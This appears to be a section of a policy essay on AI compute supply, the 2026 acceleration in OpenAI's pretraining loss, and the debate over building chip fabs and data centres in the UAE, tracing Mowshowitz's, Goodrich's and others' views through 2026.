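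So far demand seems to have kept up with supply. In 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute might be rising, which is what we would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. If many chips were idle, their owners would compete to rent them out and prices would probably fall. Todd's evidence is tentative, but it fits the engineer's prediction that developers would use new chips as they became available.

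Training runs can still have room to grow even when there is a shortage of chips to rent. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, considered this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large amounts of compute, though a reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Alexander roughly estimated in 2024 that all the world's computers together could perform 10^26 operations in about 28 hours. The comparison is crude, because nobody could link all those computers together, but it suggests that a typical leading model uses a small part of the compute that exists, and that a developer with a much better method would have a lot of room to scale it up.

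### The acceleration of 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next word or word fragment (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a lower number means better predictions.

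METR, which evaluates AI systems, analysed the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the correct answer rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

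This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before, but it does little to explain why. Raschka wished he could see the same results plotted against training compute, because a plot against dates cannot separate the effect of more chips from that of better methods.

One explanation is a compute overhang. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used up the overhang in a series of larger training runs. The timing is plausible, since the change of pace coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together, and the next big step followed within about six months. This would be a small, real case of the third row in the table: the chip supply grew while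 training stalled, and progress jumped once the problem was fixed. OpenAI's chips were presumably used for other work in the meantime. But gw did not claim to know that this happened, and AI's growing contribution to OpenAI's own research could explain some of the change.

Mowshowitz saw a similar pattern in the data from *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He noted that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. He took the figures as further evidence that AI progress was accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

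Broader measures of ability did not show the same break, so a sevenfold change in the rate of one measure does not mean that the pace of AI changed sevenfold. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a test of single predictions does not capture.

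AI progress has sped up before, when developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress at around that time on three of four measures of ability. It found no speedup on the fourth, which was built from a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had begun to use more compute when running models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. *METR Time Horizons* describes a related change in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length had been doubling every seven months, but it doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025. In both cases progress stayed continuous and people had months to notice the change. Neither case shows what would happen with AGI, because the new method would then also add a large number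 of capable researchers.

The chip supply will matter even more if AI companies decide to slow down. Pachocki proposed that they agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so models could become more capable without approaching the limit. Such limits could also create an overhang. Hadshar and Lintz gave the example of a moratorium on large training runs, which would do so directly because chips keep accumulating while developers wait. With more fabs, chips would accumulate faster and the jump when the limit is lifted could be larger. An agreement to pause would be safer if it also covered chip production.

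## Whether the chips should be made in the UAE

Mowshowitz also objected to where the chips would be made, and this objection would hold even if extra chips were harmless. He understood that Altman meant to build the factories in the UAE, a country he did not trust with them. In *AI #51* he wrote that the United States would be "utterly insane" to allow this. He wanted the United States, at a minimum, to require friend-shoring, which means placing critical production only in allied or trusted countries.

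Mowshowitz returned to the subject in late February 2024, in *AI #52*, after news that Altman was seeking US government approval to make advanced chips in the UAE. There were also reported antitrust concerns about OpenAI, which Mowshowitz thought were the wrong worry. He could not understand why the government had not simply told Altman to friend-shore the project or give it up.

Both remarks are only a few lines long, and it is unclear from either which countries count as friends. The UAE hosts American troops, and some Americans would call it an ally. When the United States agreed to sell it AI chips in 2025, one reader of Mowshowitz's *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* described the sale as a way to "friendshore" capacity. The term could therefore be used to argue for or against making the chips in the UAE. It is unclear how firmly Altman had settled on the UAE, since,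 according to early accounts of his plan, he preferred sites in the United States.

### What a host government controls

A government with a fab on its territory controls the plant's electricity, water and access to ports. It can hold up shipments, demand a share of the chips, refuse visas to foreign engineers or, in an extreme case, seize the plant. Local staff would also learn manufacturing methods they could use elsewhere.

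A seized fab would not be worth much for long, though. Advanced fabs use lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, along with American equipment and software, and they need regular maintenance and spare parts from those suppliers. The host country's main power is therefore to stop production. That power grows with the plant's share of world supply, because a replacement takes years to build.

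The company that runs a fab has a different kind of control, and TSMC, which would have run Altman's fabs, insists on keeping it. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that control of the fab was not negotiable when TSMC confirmed in October 2026 that it was discussing cooperation with Terafab, Elon Musk's chip project in Texas. But the host government could still cut off a fab's electricity, even if the operator controlled every machine in it.

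Making the chips in the UAE could undermine the argument that OpenAI should move fast to reach AGI before less careful rivals. That argument assumes that OpenAI, or at least the United States, can keep its lead. If the lead depended on chips from the UAE, the Emirati government could threaten to end it, or ask for access to the most capable models in return for continued supply. OpenAI would then have taken the extra risk of moving fast without securing the lead that was supposed to justify it.

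### The case for building in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money and energy, which Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* called key inputs for data centres. The case for building fabs there depends more on the money. A fab needs a lot of electricity, but it also needs specialised suppliers and thousands of experienced engineers, and the Gulf has few of either. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company that owns most of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, once planned to build a chip factory in the Middle East. A lack of infrastructure held the plan back, according to MEED's *TSMC and Samsung in early UAE talks*.

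Another argument is that the world depends too heavily on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and where TSMC makes most cutting-edge chips. Fabs anywhere else would reduce that dependence. But the Gulf is a questionable choice for safety because it is within range of Iranian missiles. A reader of a later article by Mowshowitz joked that the United States was trying to create "another Taiwan we have to protect".

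Supporters can also point to American leverage, since the United States can refuse licences for the equipment a Gulf fab would need and for the AI chips Gulf companies want to buy. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argued that clear standards for licensed exports give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. The leverage is real, but using it against a large fab would also hurt American companies, which would lose the chips too. Mowshowitz made a similar point about data centres in 2025, comparing the United States to a bank that has lent so much that a default is the bank's problem.

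### The 2024 warning about China

In *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, a 2024 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jimmy Goodrich set out the security case against Gulf involvement. He mentioned Altman's plan at the start. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had held early talks with Altman, had drawn scrutiny for its apparently close ties to China, though it had since reduced some of its investments there.

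Goodrich was more worried that Chinese researchers could use powerful computers in the Gulf that they could not get at home. Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology owned several supercomputers, and its founder had recently advertised them on a trip to China. The university had also hosted visiting fellows from Chinese universities linked to the military. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute had bought thousands of Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China, and had received Chinese government researchers to discuss collaborating on AI. Huawei and SenseTime, two Chinese companies on American blacklists, were expanding in the region.

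These are good reasons to worry about who can log in to a Gulf data centre, but they have little bearing on fabs. Goodrich opposed the fabs mainly on economic grounds. He argued that a rapid expansion would take scarce engineers from existing chipmakers and, if it somehow succeeded, would flood the market. Demand for AI chips has so far given little support to the fear of a glut, though nobody has tried an expansion as large as Altman's plan.

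Goodrich also proposed an alternative, a very large American venture that would make only advanced AI chips. It shows what friend-shoring might look like. OpenAI, SoftBank and other AI companies would join chip designers, manufacturers and the federal government, and the customers would put in some of the money, which would assure the chipmakers of demand. TSMC already used this model in Germany and Japan, where its projects were moving faster than its delayed factory in Arizona. Goodrich's proposal would meet Mowshowitz's objection to the UAE but not his objection to the extra chips.

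### The 2025 deal to sell chips to the Gulf

In May 2025 President Trump visited the Gulf and announced agreements to sell large numbers of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the plans included a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 would lead construction, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The researcher Lennart Heim calculated that the full campus could run up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. Bloomberg reported that American companies would get 80% of the chips sent to the UAE and G42 would get 20%. The administration had just withdrawn the Biden government's diffusion rule, which limited how many AI chips most countries could buy.

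These agreements were about running chips in the Gulf rather than making them there. Mowshowitz examined them at length in ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*. He still did not consider the UAE or Saudi Arabia reliable allies, but he thought the United States could put many data centres there without trusting them if they accepted the necessary controls. The two countries could profit from their investment and use some of the compute locally while Americans controlled the rest.

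He concluded that the deal was justifiable only if all of these conditions were true:

1. Security is robust. The chips stay under American physical control, the United States decides what they are used for and keeps the leverage, and both countries can be counted on to remain friendly.
2. The United States could not have obtained a substantially better deal.
3. The deal makes a major difference to how many advanced chips the United States or China can put to use. This would be so if American companies would otherwise have lacked the money or electricity to run most of these chips, or if China had spare chips and nowhere to run them.
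4. The partnerships are worth more diplomatically than they appeared to be from public information.

Even then, he meant only that the deal would help the United States compete with China. He deliberately set aside the possibility that AI far more capable than people would be a disaster no matter who built it.

The government had not published the security terms, so Mowshowitz could not tell whether the first condition was met, and officials' public statements did not reassure him. David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, had said that an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks". Mowshowitz replied that someone could replace the chips inside a rack with dummies. He was more worried about remote access, which allows a Chinese company to use a chip without moving it. ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, added that in 2022 the Commerce Department had only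 two people in China to inspect sites. Mowshowitz also raised more than once the host's ability to cut the power, which no security agreement would remove.

On the second condition, Schneider thought the United States had given too much away. He argued that the Gulf states' alternative to American chips was "no chips", because China could not make enough to supply them. He thought Washington could at least have demanded that American cloud companies be able to switch the chips off. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, also thought the United States had considerable leverage.

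Supporters and critics disagreed most about the third condition. Mowshowitz assumed that the supply of advanced chips was essentially fixed and that large American companies could afford to buy all of them. If so, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi meant one fewer in the United States, and Gulf money added nothing. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the agreements would strengthen the supply of compute to the United States, and that Washington could deal with the security concerns.

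The need for electricity was the better argument for the deal. The economist Tyler Cowen thought that local opposition would prevent Americans from building data centres fast enough, and said he would probably make the deals if he were president, though he had little confidence in anyone's judgement, including his own. Mowshowitz answered that the shortage was a policy choice. One of his readers pointed out that American power use averages about 440 gigawatts, so the whole campus would add only about 1%. That comparison understates the problem, because a data centre needs its power in one place and at all hours, but it suggests that the United States had other options.

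Altman, whose company was to be a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, told Sacks that the deal was "extremely smart" and apologised for the "naive people" criticising it.

### How far Mowshowitz had moved

In 2024 Mowshowitz rejected fabs in the UAE outright, and in 2025 he accepted that data centres there might be justified on strict terms. His position changed less than this suggests, because he was now judging data centres rather than fabs, and his opinion of the Gulf governments was much the same. He did say that recent discussions had persuaded him those governments were probably somewhat more important strategically than he had realised, and that geopolitics was not his speciality.

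His argument about a fixed supply of chips, for example, applies to the data centres but not to fabs, which would add to the supply. If more chips are good, Gulf money could therefore have done more good in Altman's plan than in the 2025 deal.

The security risks also differ. A government that seized a data centre could use its chips immediately and for years, whereas one that seized a fab would soon run out of parts but could do far more damage to everyone else's supply. Mowshowitz did not make this comparison, and it does not clearly rule out fabs under all conditions. His outright refusal makes most sense for a project as large as Altman's, because even with perfect American oversight inside the plants, one government could halt a large part of the world's production. For a single fab, conditions like those he set in 2025 might have been enough.

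### The talks on a TSMC factory

Discussion of a fab in the UAE continued after Altman's original proposal. Later in 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had each discussed building there. According to The Decoder, TSMC's complex could cost more than $100 billion, and under the proposed terms the UAE would pay while the United States oversaw operations. Dey and Mishra write that Washington feared American AI technology would reach China through the Gulf. Taiwan News reported that a Mubadala spokesperson called chips a strategic priority but said there were no detailed plans for a plant in the UAE.

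The talks resumed under Trump. By May 2025 TSMC had held several rounds with Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, and MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. They were discussing a group of six plants like the one TSMC was building in Arizona, according to Notebookcheck, and American security concerns were still a major obstacle.

At TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting on 3 June, its chairman, C. C. Wei, was asked whether the company might build a fab in the Middle East and answered "Absolutely not", according to TrendForce. There appear to have been no new talks since.

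TSMC has expanded in the United States instead. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its planned American investment, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). This is roughly the friend-shoring Mowshowitz wanted, though TSMC had its own commercial and political reasons.

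The UAE does have a smaller chip project. Lockheed Martin (2026) signed an agreement in May to help set up a plant there that will design and assemble chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine in one package. That is far simpler than making advanced chips from raw silicon. The Gulf can evidently also help pay for chips without hosting the fabs, since Emirati money backs GlobalFoundries, which is based in New York. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement* that GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to supply TSMC with silicon interposers, the layers that connect chips inside a package.

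### The Gulf data centres

The data centres have gone ahead, but slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). That is a tiny fraction of what the full Abu Dhabi campus could hold. Washington relaxed its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026, and in October Humain announced plans to install about 27,000 more Nvidia processors.

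The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, which partly addresses Goodrich's warning if the UAE keeps its word. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. Mowshowitz had worried most about this kind of access.

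The first serious damage came from military attack, a danger Mowshowitz had not emphasised. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming the Abu Dhabi project as a possible target. By September Emirati officials were planning to spread most of the campus across the country and considering putting parts of it underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 said work was on schedule, and the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the intended total, were due to start running by year-end. A fab would be even harder to protect, since nobody can divide it among a dozen sites or quickly replace its machines.

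American policy has also been unpredictable. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened to penalise American technology companies that build data centres abroad, although he had helped to launch the Abu Dhabi campus. He had not yet put the idea to his team, according to MercoPress' *Trump threatens to penalise tech companies that build data centres* (2026), and he named no law that would allow it. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) put the value of the region's planned data centres at $153 billion.
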